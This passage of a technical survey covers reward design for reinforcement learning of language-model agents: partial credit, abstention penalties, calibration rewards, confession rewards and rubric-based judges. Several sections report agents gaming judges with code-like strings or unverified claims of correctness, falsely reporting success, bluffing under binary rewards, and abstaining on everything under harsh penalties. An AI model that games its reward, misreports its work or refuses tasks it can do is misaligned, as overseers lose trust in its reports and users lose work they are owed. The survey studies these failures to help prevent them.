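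In the same study, when the researchers gave the credit for correct fields only to the turns in which fields changed, the result fell to 0.510, below that of the untrained model. In 98% of the attempts, all the progress happened in one turn, the final write to the database. Before that, the agent has to look up the customer, the order and the replacement product, but those lookups received no credit because they change no field. Giving the credit to random turns did about equally badly (0.513). The graded score helped only when every turn of an attempt shared the credit, as in ordinary GRPO.

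### When success is already common enough to learn from

Partial credit has less to add once pass/fail results vary. Kumar and colleagues repeated their full training procedure with a graded reward in place of exact match, which gives 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else. The graded reward was the F1 score, a standard measure of token overlap. If $P$ is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, then

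$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The model trained with the binary reward averaged 48.0% exact match across five benchmarks, and the one trained with F1 averaged 48.2%. F1 helped on factual questions, raising the score from 21.1% to 22.9% on MuSiQue, where the model has to combine facts from several searches, but it worsened results on GSM8K (school mathematics) and FinQA (calculations from financial reports).

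Token overlap can give a wrong number a high score. If the reference is "12.4 million dollars" and the model answers "14.2 million dollars", two of the three words match, so the wrong answer earns 0.67. For a question about a person or a place, an answer that shares most of its words with the reference is more likely to be nearly right.

The algorithm probably also reduced the need for grades. It uses a critic instead of comparing attempts within a group, so the agent can learn from a failure even when every other attempt at the question has failed, because the critic had predicted some chance of success and the result fell short of it. The code generation experiment in the previous section fits the same pattern, since credit for tests passed sped up early learning but did not improve the final result.

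Wang and Ammanabrolu also tested milestones, using TextWorld games in which the untrained model succeeded 29% of the time. They varied how often the game gave a reward and trained the model with two algorithms, PPO and RLOO. RLOO compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts in its group.

| Reward frequency | Success with PPO | Success with RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| About every 10 steps (completion only) | 41% | 35% |
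| About every 3 steps | 29% | 55% |
| Nearly every step | 58% | 55% |

Both algorithms learned something when rewarded only for final success, and both did better with the most frequent rewards. In the middle setting, RLOO got the full benefit but PPO got none. With only one figure per setting, it is hard to know whether PPO's dip would appear again in another run.

### When the points do not track success

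Partial credit looks worst in an experiment by Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*. They trained agents on τ-bench's airline tasks and tested them four times on each of 50 different airline tasks from its successor. Besides the final pass/fail result, the agents received points at every turn. A tool call that exactly matched the reference solution earned 1 point, and a partial match earned at least 0.5. Any lookup earned 0.3 and any other change to the database 0.1, while errors and repeated calls were penalized slightly. A 30-billion-parameter model passed 58% of the tests before training. Training on the final result alone raised this to 68%, but training with the points lowered it to 54%.

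Partial credit probably doesn't explain most of that 14-point gap. The researchers attribute 70% of it to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update and was three times as high in the run without points. That run also lasted only 60 updates, while the run with points lasted 187. An earlier run that rewarded only the final result, using plain GRPO for 480 updates, also ended at 54%.

The researchers estimate that the remaining 30% of the gap came from the points themselves. In the 5,952 attempts they examined, lookups were as common in failures as in successes, so the 0.3 points added noise. In failed attempts, the penalty for the final result outweighed these points, so training discouraged lookups that the agent needed. Database changes that were not in the reference solution also earned points, although they were slightly more common in failures.

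Modecrua and colleagues then used data to set the points. For each type of action, they measured the correlation between its presence in an attempt and success. They made the points proportional to this correlation and gave none where it was close to zero. The points for lookups dropped to 0, and those for the other database changes dropped to −0.1. The method still passes later rewards back to earlier turns, so a lookup that leads to a correct booking gets some of the credit.

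The large model reached 69.5% with the corrected points and 68.0% with the final result alone, a small difference for 200 test conversations. The fairest comparison in the study may be between two runs of a smaller model with the same learning rate, the same penalty for moving away from the reference model and the same number of updates. The run without points passed 64.6% and the run with corrected points passed 62.0%, a difference also too small to show which is better. Checking points against success seems to have removed most of the harm, but there is little evidence that the corrected points work better than rewarding only the outcome.

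Partial credit that correlates with success before training can also stop doing so during training. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model to score each step of a WebShop session so that the step scores added up to the session's final reward. The scores therefore tracked the outcome on the data used to fit the model. When the researchers trained an agent on the step scores alone, its success rate rose and then fell, while the average step score kept rising. The agent's behaviour had changed, and the scores no longer reliably tracked success.

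### Exploring with step scores and training on outcomes

Liu and colleagues based a method on that observation. In each cycle, it uses the step scores to find new behaviour and the final outcome to decide what to keep.

1. A copy of the agent trains on the step scores for three updates.
2. The copy attempts a batch of tasks. The training program discards the step scores of these attempts, replaces them with the final outcome reward, and stores the attempts.
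3. The main agent trains for three updates on outcome rewards only. In each update, seven eighths of the data are its own attempts and one eighth are stored attempts, with the highest-scoring ones chosen first.

The copy may learn bad habits from the step scores, but an attempt that ends badly now gets a low score, and the next cycle starts with a fresh copy of the main agent. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the success rate over plain GRPO from 65.1% to 70.6% on WebShop and from 69.0% to 74.7% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. With PPO, the gain on WebShop was 12 points. Success rates on WebShop typically varied by about five points between repetitions, so the GRPO gain there is not reliable on its own, but the average rose in all twelve comparisons across models, algorithms and environments.

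The copy's attempts and updates require extra computation, which might have explained the gain. To test this, the researchers trained the copy on outcome rewards instead and changed nothing else. Success on WebShop was then 64.1%, about the same as with plain GRPO. The choice of stored attempts mattered even more. When the main agent learned from a random selection, mostly failures early in training, it succeeded only 12.8% of the time.

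In the shop exchange, credit for correct fields could serve the same purpose as the step scores. It would encourage the copy to write exchanges, some of which would have the right colour. The main agent would learn from those, while C would still score zero and B would still pass.

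## Does rewarding success teach agents to guess or to overclaim?

When a success earns 1 and both a wrong result and "I could not do it" earn 0, an attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ earns $p$ on average, so trying scores better than giving up however small $p$ is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of grading encourages models to bluff. Two of the benchmarks they examined, the mathematics tests Omni-MATH and MATH, mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Both use a language model as the grader, and it may occasionally accept a bluff, which slightly raises the average score for guessing. Their argument is mainly about tests, but the arithmetic is the same when developers use such a score as a training reward.

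Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *TruthRL*. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to answer factual questions, and allowed it to abstain by saying "I don't know". One version learned from a binary reward, which treated abstaining like a wrong answer. The other learned from a ternary reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The table gives average percentages over four sets of questions.

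| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From memory:* untrained | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| binary reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| ternary reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| *With retrieved documents:* untrained | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| binary reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| ternary reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

Training with a binary reward almost eliminated "I don't know" answers. When the model answered from memory, right answers rose by about 5 percentage points and wrong ones by about 10. When it had documents to read, wrong answers fell because it also learned to answer many more questions correctly. So rewarding success teaches guessing, but it doesn't always increase errors.

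### When an attempt is worth making

Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-\lambda$. An attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ is then worth

$$p - \lambda(1-p) = (1+\lambda)p - \lambda$$

This is positive only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold is 50% at $\lambda = 1$, 75% at $\lambda = 3$ and about 95% at $\lambda = 20$. Kalai and colleagues propose including the threshold in a test's instructions. For a threshold $t$, the matching penalty is $t/(1-t)$, so if the instructions are to answer only when more than 75% confident, a mistake would lose 3 points. They suggest doing the same for SWE-bench, a benchmark that grades software patches as pass or fail.

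In the shop exchange, C counts as a wrong answer and D as an abstention, which gives these group-relative advantages.

| Rollout | Reward, λ = 1 | Advantage | Reward, λ = 3 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: asks, makes the right exchange | 1 | +0.90 | 1 | +0.76 |
| B: makes the right exchange without asking | 1 | +0.90 | 1 | +0.76 |
| C: orders the wrong colour, reports success | −1 | −1.51 | −3 | −1.68 |
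| D: finds nothing, reports that honestly | 0 | −0.30 | 0 | +0.15 |

C now does worst under either penalty. With $\lambda = 3$, the advantages are the same as those from the field-by-field score in the previous section, except that the values for C and D are swapped.

D's honest stop becomes less likely at $\lambda = 1$ and more likely at $\lambda = 3$. Two of the three rollouts that attempted the exchange got it right, which is above the 50% threshold for $\lambda = 1$ but below the 75% threshold for $\lambda = 3$. In general, whenever the rewards in a group differ, abstaining gets a positive advantage exactly when the success rate among the attempts is below $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Choosing $\lambda$ therefore means deciding how many successful exchanges the shop would give up to avoid one wrong parcel.

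To apply this reward, the scorer has to recognise D as an abstention. A program can check that the database is unchanged, but something also has to read D's message. The penalty applies to C's wrong order, so C would have lost the same $\lambda$ even if it had told the customer that it was unsure about the colour. In question answering, a wrong answer is a false statement, but an agent can act wrongly and report it honestly.

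### The cost of caution

With retrieved documents, Wei and colleagues' ternary reward lowered the share of wrong answers by 29 percentage points compared with the binary reward, but it also lowered the share of right answers by 8 points. The loss of right answers was larger on MuSiQue, where they fell from 26.1% to 15.0% while wrong answers fell from 73.7% to 15.9%. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) also conclude that moderate rewards for abstaining can reduce errors without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

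*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) varied the penalty while training Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With $\lambda = 1$, fewer than 2% of its answers were wrong, and it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. It had learned to tell which puzzles it could probably solve.

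A larger model showed a similar trade-off on difficult MATH problems. Setting $\lambda = 1$ reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.3% and lowered right answers by only about one percentage point. At $\lambda = 10$, wrong answers fell to 2.8%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems, and right answers fell to about 63%, from about 89% without a penalty.

Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt was not enough to stop models from guessing. Mohamadi and colleagues told eleven leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% of answers wrong.

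Training with a severe penalty can make a model abstain too much. At $\lambda = 20$, the small puzzle model ended up abstaining on every puzzle. At $\lambda = 10$, abstention on the easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training before falling to about 10%. At the start of training, few puzzles clear a threshold of 95%, so abstaining is the better choice at the model's current ability, but a model that always abstains never produces the successes it could learn from.

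Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse this trap in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*. They give a reward of 1 for success, $c$ for a safe fallback and 0 for an error, so an attempt has a higher expected reward than the fallback only if its chance of success is above $c$. When a policy almost always falls back, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability of doing anything else. In a maze where the agent could look for the goal or walk to an easily reached safe square, training with $c = 0.4$ soon produced agents that always chose the safe square. With the RLOO algorithm, this happened at every value of $c$ they tried from 0.3 upward, while at 0.1 the agent almost stopped using the safe square.

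Their remedy, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity for each task:

$$(1-c)\log \Pr(\text{success}) + c\log\big(1-\Pr(\text{error})\big)$$

The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes rarer, so the algorithm gives a rare success a large weight. It also changes the best policy. If each attempt at a task succeeds with a fixed probability $p$, the best policy is to always try when $p \geq c$, and otherwise to try with probability $(1-c)/(1-p)$. At $c = 0.5$ and $p = 0.1$, the agent would still try 56% of the time, whereas the best policy under the plain ternary reward would be never to try. The agent therefore keeps practising hard tasks, and some of its attempts end in errors.

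The compromise worked well on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. A 4-billion-parameter model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time when the prompt encouraged it to attempt everything, and 8.9% when the prompt asked for the most caution. Its rate of right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

### Letting the user choose the threshold

A fixed penalty builds one level of caution into a model. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by training a single model to follow whatever confidence threshold the prompt states. An earlier attempt by other researchers had failed, and He and colleagues trace the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With that division, the size of the penalty has no effect on the advantages when a group contains at most two different rewards, as most groups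 did. Mohamadi and colleagues had avoided this problem in their puzzle experiments by using a version of GRPO without the division.

Without the division, however, large penalties can dominate the updates and make training unstable. RLEC, a method from He and colleagues, therefore gradually scales down all the rewards for high thresholds during training. This doesn't change whether answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, because every reward at a given threshold is multiplied by the same positive number.

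Stating an accuracy threshold in the prompt makes a model more cautious, but it doesn't guarantee that accuracy. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% made a 4-billion-parameter model abstain on about 49% of questions instead of 19%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, well short of the requested 90%. The shortfall depends heavily on the subject. A 30-billion-parameter model met its targets on school mathematics but missed them by an average of 37 percentage points on SimpleQA-Verified, which tests factual knowledge.

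### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also state how sure it is and leave the decision to the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer together with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared error is the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts.

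Suppose the answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 60%, it loses 0.16 when right and 0.36 when wrong, or 0.24 on average, which leaves an expected reward of 0.36. Stating 90% leaves 0.27, and stating 100% leaves 0.20. Excessive modesty costs reward too, since stating 30% also leaves 0.27. For any chance $p$ of being right,

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model therefore does best by stating $q = p$. The remaining $p^2$ grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

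On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, RLCR reached 62.1% accuracy, close to the 63.0% from a binary reward. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with the binary reward. A model that always claimed certainty and was right 63% of the time would also have an error of 0.37. In mathematics, the error was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the binary reward. The HotpotQA models were less well calibrated on other kinds of questions, with an error of 0.21 after RLCR and 0.46 after binary training. The untrained model's error on those questions was 0.40, so binary training made calibration slightly worse.

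The two parts of the reward have to be in balance. If the squared error counts double, an honest model's expected reward becomes $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. On questions that hard, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence beats an honest attempt because it earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for such deliberate errors in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model after training with different rewards. Some of the HotpotQA questions lacked documents needed to answer them.

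| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 41.9% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Squared error alone, as a penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy on HotpotQA fell proportionally more on the hard questions, and on DeepMath the model stopped attempting answers altogether. Some models trained with badly balanced rewards wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same doubled penalty did almost no damage on BigMath, so a flawed reward can look harmless on one set of tasks.

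In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models to answer questions from retrieved documents, using a reward that accounts for both confidence and abstention. They measure the model's confidence as the average probability of its generated tokens, and penalise confident errors more than hesitant ones. The reward for abstaining depends on the results of the other attempts at the same question. It is about +0.44 if one of six attempted answers is right, and about −0.44 if five are right.

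They report better results than TruthRL, but the gain is clear for only one of their two models. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average share of right answers rose from about 38% to 40%, and the share of wrong ones fell from 23% to 19%. With Llama 3 8B, both shares fell by about 6 percentage points, so that model mainly became more cautious. Calibration error fell by 30.8% on average relative to the untrained models, but it remained between 0.13 and 0.35.

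### Stopping in the middle of a task

Most of this evidence comes from question answering, where the model decides once whether to answer. An agent faces this decision at every turn, and its earlier actions may already have done damage. Arora and colleagues tested a simple case of this with Minesweeper, a puzzle game in which uncovering a mine ends the game. They counted finishing the board as a success, hitting a mine as an error, and running out of turns before either as a safe fallback.

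They trained Qwen3-4B on games designed to take eight turns and tested it on 500 games designed to take twelve. With a reward for success alone, the agent finished 67.4% of the boards and hit a mine in 17.0%. With a fallback reward of $c = 0.5$, it finished 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. The agent trained on success alone made many of its mistakes late in the game, when a safe move that left the board unfinished earned nothing, while a gamble might still win. The researchers suggest that the fallback reward guided the other agent toward safer positions from which it could finish more easily. An agent trained using ordinary RLOO with the same fallback reward learned never to finish a board.

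This is encouraging, but a game program can detect with certainty whether the agent hit a mine. In a shop or a software project, designers have to decide what counts as stopping safely, and an agent that gives up halfway through a change may leave things worse than before. Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents or long tasks.

Stopping can also serve as a request for help. Mohamadi and colleagues passed each puzzle from their most cautious model to progressively less cautious ones until one answered. This solved 88.1% of the puzzles with 2.2 model calls on average. Asking a customer a question mid-task is harder, because the agent has to know what information is missing and use the reply.

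### Rewarding a separate confession

An agent can also claim to have done something it didn't do, which is one of the faults Cao and colleagues counted in successful τ-bench runs. If admitting a fault lowers the task reward, the agent has a reason to hide it. For example, if B lost its point for admitting that it hadn't asked the customer, it would do better to keep quiet whenever the scorer was unlikely to detect the omission.

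OpenAI researchers Barak, Wu, Chen and Joglekar propose separate rewards for the task and for honesty, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. After the task, the model writes a confession, which is rewarded only for honesty. The model keeps its original task reward even if it confesses to misbehaviour. They compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where people can report their own wrongdoing and keep what they gained from it.

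In the shop, B would keep its reward of 1 for the correct exchange and earn a further reward for disclosing that it had skipped the confirmation. The developers would learn about the shortcut, but the task reward would still reinforce it. C could confess only if it had detected that it had entered the wrong colour. The scorer must also be able to tell whether a confession is true and complete. Barak and colleagues expect the honesty reward to be harder to exploit than ordinary task rewards, but they only hypothesize that such training will produce maximally honest confessions.

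## Can checklists and judge models replace tests?

No program can test whether medical advice is sound or whether a web page looks good. For such tasks, designers often use a judge model. They can ask it for one overall score or give it a rubric, which breaks the task into criteria that are easier to check one by one. The judge must be accurate enough to train on and stay accurate as the agent learns what earns a high score.

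### From a list of criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, using a reference answer as a guide. A judge model then marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

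Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. The researchers used weights of 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. They worded the criteria for common mistakes positively, such as "the response avoids misinformation", and gave them a weight of 0.9. With a single criterion that a program can check, the formula reduces to pass or fail. With several, it has the same weakness as other forms of partial credit, because an answer can earn points on the easy criteria and fail the one that matters.

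Alternatively, the judge can read the whole rubric and give one score from 1 to 10. Researchers then don't have to choose numerical weights, but they can't see how the judge weighed the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall with this holistic version. They found the weighted sum easier to interpret but harder to tune.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained with GRPO and tested on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, which grades answers against rubrics written by doctors. In every row of the table, the judge gave one overall score during training.

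| What the judge had besides the question and the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A rubric written without a reference answer worked about as well as the reference answer, and combining them worked better still. HealthBench also grades by rubric, so it may favour models trained with rubrics. But rubric training also helped on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy there was up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than after training on a plain 1–10 score. Using the same rubric for every question worked less well because it missed what each question needed.

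### The shop exchange under a rubric

These experiments scored single answers. A rubric for an agent must also cover the agent's actions, so the score depends on what information the judge receives.

Suppose the shop's rubric gives 1 point for the right exchange, 1 for making no change without confirmation, 0.7 for an accurate report and 0.3 for a clear message. The scores below are the points earned divided by the total of 3, for a judge that has access to the database log and for one that has only the conversation.

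| Rollout | Score with the log | Advantage | Score from the conversation alone | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: asks, makes the right exchange | 1.00 | +1.53 | 1.00 | +1 |
| B: makes the right exchange without asking | 0.67 | −0.12 | 0.67 | −1 |
| C: orders the wrong colour, reports success | 0.43 | −1.28 | 1.00 | +1 |
| D: finds nothing, reports that honestly | 0.67 | −0.12 | 0.67 | −1 |

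With the log, A comes first and C last, as a shop manager would want. B and D tie, and separating them would require different weights or another criterion. Without the log, the judge treats C's false report as true and gives it full marks, so training reinforces it as strongly as A's correct exchange.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a similar problem with written answers. Models learned to claim that their answers were correct, and the judge could give these answers high scores. The researchers changed the judge's instructions so that such claims alone earned nothing, and the judge had to quote the text that met each content criterion. These changes would not catch C, because the judge could quote the sentence saying that the black bottle is on its way. The judge needs the log to find out that the sentence is false.

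### Judges that read and judges that run

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) assesses training signals by their scalability, faithfulness and robustness. A scalable signal can score the huge number of attempts that training needs. A faithful one measures most of what the user wanted. A robust one stays accurate on unusual outputs, including those from an agent trained against it.

Alibaba's Qwen team argues that most signals have only two of these properties. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. Judge models are also easy to run at scale and cover more, but a stronger agent can exploit their mistakes. Expert reviewers' scores reflect what the user wants and are hard to game, but there are too few reviewers to score every attempt.

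The team's static judge for web pages reads the source code and screenshots, then fills in a checklist averaging about 26 items. Its ranking of eight models on 671 tasks correlated strongly with the human ranking (0.81 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). But when it compared individual pairs of pages, its verdicts matched people's only 34% to 41% of the time. Ties probably explain part of this, since random guessing would match half the time if every comparison had a winner.

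A judge can rank models well despite many individual mistakes, because random errors average out over hundreds of tasks. But GRPO learns by comparing attempts at the same task, where random errors slow learning and consistent errors push the agent in the wrong direction. When the team trained models on static judges, the models learned to write longer and longer styling code and scripts, which raised their scores.

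The team's answer was a judge that operates the page:

1. A planner model reads the page's structure and writes a list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form.
2. A program carries out the actions in a browser and records what happens.
3. A judge model scores the recording and the source code against the checklist.

The planner writes the whole list at once, because an agent that chose each action after seeing the last result would use more compute and could compound its errors. Training with this judge produced higher test scores than training with the static judges, and code length stayed stable.

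The team also used the interactive judge to choose the best of four attempts as training examples. Training on these examples raised a model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84. The score of 78 is from the same model before this extra training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the judge's choices.

Whole software projects are harder to check. For these, the Qwen Team built an evaluator agent that turns the specification into a checklist, inspects the code, runs its own tests and gives an overall score. The agent scored up to four attempts, from different models, at each of 104 tasks, and the team compared its scores with the results of each project's original tests. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of tasks on which the attempt the evaluator scored highest also did best on the original tests. With four attempts, a random choice would be right about a quarter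 of the time.

| Prompt version | Main change | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run tests instead of only reading the code | 57.9% |
| 2 | Test the whole program from end to end | 63.9% |
| 3 | Don't repair the code, rely on its own tests or excuse failures | 62.4% |
| 4 | Read only the parts of the code that matter | 67.4% |
| 5 | Follow long lists of forbidden commands and extra procedures | 59.6% |

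The team conclude that moderately detailed instructions help, while too many overwhelm the evaluator. That is plausible, but the evidence for the drop at version 5 is weak. Another measure, which compares the evaluator's full ranking of the attempts with the ranking by tests, hardly changed between versions 4 and 5 (0.473 and 0.471). Version 4 also scored only 62.6% in a separate comparison with what appears to be the same model, so differences of about five points may be noise.

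A high score from the evaluator also doesn't mean that a project works. The team treat a score of 8 as a pass, but projects that version 4 of the evaluator scored at 8 or above averaged 0.625 out of 1 on the original tests. Some of those tests may check details that the specification left open.

The team used the evaluator to select examples for fine-tuning, which is less demanding than supplying rewards for reinforcement learning. A model trained on 9,139 selected attempts scored 23.5, compared with 21.6 for a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen attempts. Training on all 19,050 attempts gave 24.8.

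A judge that runs code still needs the right tests. In their SWE-Gym experiments, Wang and Ammanabrolu also trained agents on tests written by models. The untrained agent had a success rate of 4%. Training raised this to 7.2% with tests from CodeRM-8B, a small test-writing model, and to 9.3% with tests from GPT-4.1. Rewarding the agent for the share of real tests it passed raised it to 22%.

The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the evaluation was small and may have favoured the agent trained on real tests. Still, the result doesn't support replacing existing tests with model-written ones. Model-written tests may be better than nothing where no tests exist.

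### Is checking easier than doing?

One argument for judge models is that checking a solution is easier than producing one. This is true of a Sudoku puzzle, where anyone can check a completed grid by looking for repeated digits. It is also true of C's order, where the colour field shows the mistake. D's report is harder to check, because to find out whether the shop really had no replacement, the judge has to search the stock, as D should have done.

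Checking an agent's work is often easier than doing it because the checker has information the agent lacks. The tests in SWE-Gym come from projects whose developers had already fixed the problem. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, model-written rubrics worked better when the model had a reference answer.

It also helps to give the judge a narrow question. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks in a simulated smartphone with email, calendar and shopping apps. Its verifier has a list of the changes the agent should make. A program checks exact details, such as which email the agent replied to, and a judge model decides only whether flexible text, such as the wording of the reply, is equivalent. On 450 attempts that people had labelled, the verifier agreed with the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. A judge model working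 alone agreed 72% of the time, and only 53% of the attempts it accepted were correct, so training on its judgments would have reinforced almost as many failures as successes.

Checking can be a large part of the work on a whole software project. The Qwen Team point out that a full check could need hundreds of tests, and that different implementations fail in different ways. They argue that coding agents can now produce a sophisticated solution more easily than anyone can reliably verify one. They also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide every interesting question about what programs do. Many particular programs are still easy to check, however.

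### Why an accurate judge can fail in training

Designers usually measure a judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs, but training moves the agent toward whatever outputs the judge scores highly. Froger and colleagues saw their agent exploit the judge when they used an early version of their verifier as a reward. In search tasks, the only change the agent has to make is to send its answer, so the reward depended heavily on the judge model. The agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex strings that looked like code, which led the judge to accept wrong answers. The researchers stopped the exploit in later experiments by adding a check on the message's style, using the same check for every task.

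*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem with a simple model of the judge's score:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, $B$ is the judge's bias and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. If the bias adds the same amount to every attempt, it cancels out of the group-relative advantage. A bias toward long answers, flattery or claims of having checked the work doesn't cancel, because attempts differ in these features. Training can then increase $B$ while $r_{\text{true}}$ stays the same or falls.

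Even a very rare judging error can matter. Suppose a model never solves a certain task before training, and the judge wrongly accepts one in 10,000 of its attempts. With the penalty for moving away from the reference model set at $\beta = 0.1$, one extra point of reward multiplies an attempt's odds at the optimum by about 22,000, as the first section showed. Attempts that the judge wrongly accepts would then make up about 69% of the trained model's output on this task.

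If the untrained model could solve the task 10% of the time, training would reinforce real successes as much as false ones, and the real ones would still outnumber the false ones by 1,000 to 1. So a judge's rare errors are most dangerous on tasks the agent can't yet do, or when fooling the judge earns a higher reward than doing the work.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) looks for this kind of failure by scoring answers with two judges, the one used in training and a stronger one from a different model family. If the training judge's scores rise during training while the stronger judge's scores fall, a fixed bias in either judge can't be the cause, because it would only make that judge's scores consistently higher or lower.

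A stronger judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on a medical model trained with a strong judge. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared its answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. The rubric rewarded answers for including particular points but didn't fully cover qualities such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness.

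*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same pattern in clinical consultations. Training raised coverage of the rubric's items by five points but lowered appropriateness by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. This happened with both model sizes and in every repetition. The researchers attribute the problem to adding up the criteria, because an answer can score higher by covering more items even as it becomes less suitable for the patient. The measured decline was smaller when the judge came from the same model family as the training judge.

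These results also make Gunjal and colleagues' gains on HealthBench harder to interpret, because HealthBench grades by rubric too and could miss a decline in anything its rubrics leave out.

### Updating the rubric during training

A fixed rubric can also stop being informative. For one of the trained models in *OPD Before RL*, all eight answers received full rubric credit in 41.2% of the groups, so the rubric gave the model nothing to learn from in those groups. *EvoRubrics* (2026) points out that early in training, while the policy is still weak, a strict rubric may instead give every answer a low score. According to *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), most methods still keep the rubric, or the model that writes it, fixed throughout training.

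*EvoRubrics* instead trains a rubric writer against the policy, so that the criteria change as the answers improve. *EvoRubric* (2026), a different method with almost the same name, keeps a fixed base rubric, adds new criteria during training and drops those that no longer separate good answers from bad. The fixed part is a useful safeguard, because a model that searches for differences between answers could find ones that don't matter.

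*Rubric Dropout* uses a simpler method, hiding a random selection of the criteria at each training step to make it harder for the policy to tailor its answers to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins. Neither method guarantees that the rubric includes everything that matters.

These methods mainly train models to write better text. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to agent training. Its method trains a model to hold supportive conversations and writes a new rubric for each turn. It samples several replies to each turn and scores them all with that turn's rubric, so GRPO can still compare them fairly.

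*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) updates a rubric using an agent's recorded failures. But it uses the rubric to improve the agent's harness, the software around the model, rather than as a reward for training the model. The Qwen Team argue that evaluators and agents should improve together, but they leave joint training with their repository evaluator to future work.

### Using a judge alongside a check

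A judge can also add detail to a check that designers already trust. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes research in which combining checkable rewards with rubric rewards worked better than using either alone.

Fan and colleagues tested this idea on agents that search the web, run code and read files. They trained a reward model called Agent-RRM to read an agent's whole trajectory, write a critique of its mistakes and give a score between 0 and 1. The training examples for Agent-RRM came from a larger language model, and it judges trajectories without seeing the correct answer. The agent's reward combines this score with a check of the final answer:

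$$R = R_{\text{check}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{judge}}$$

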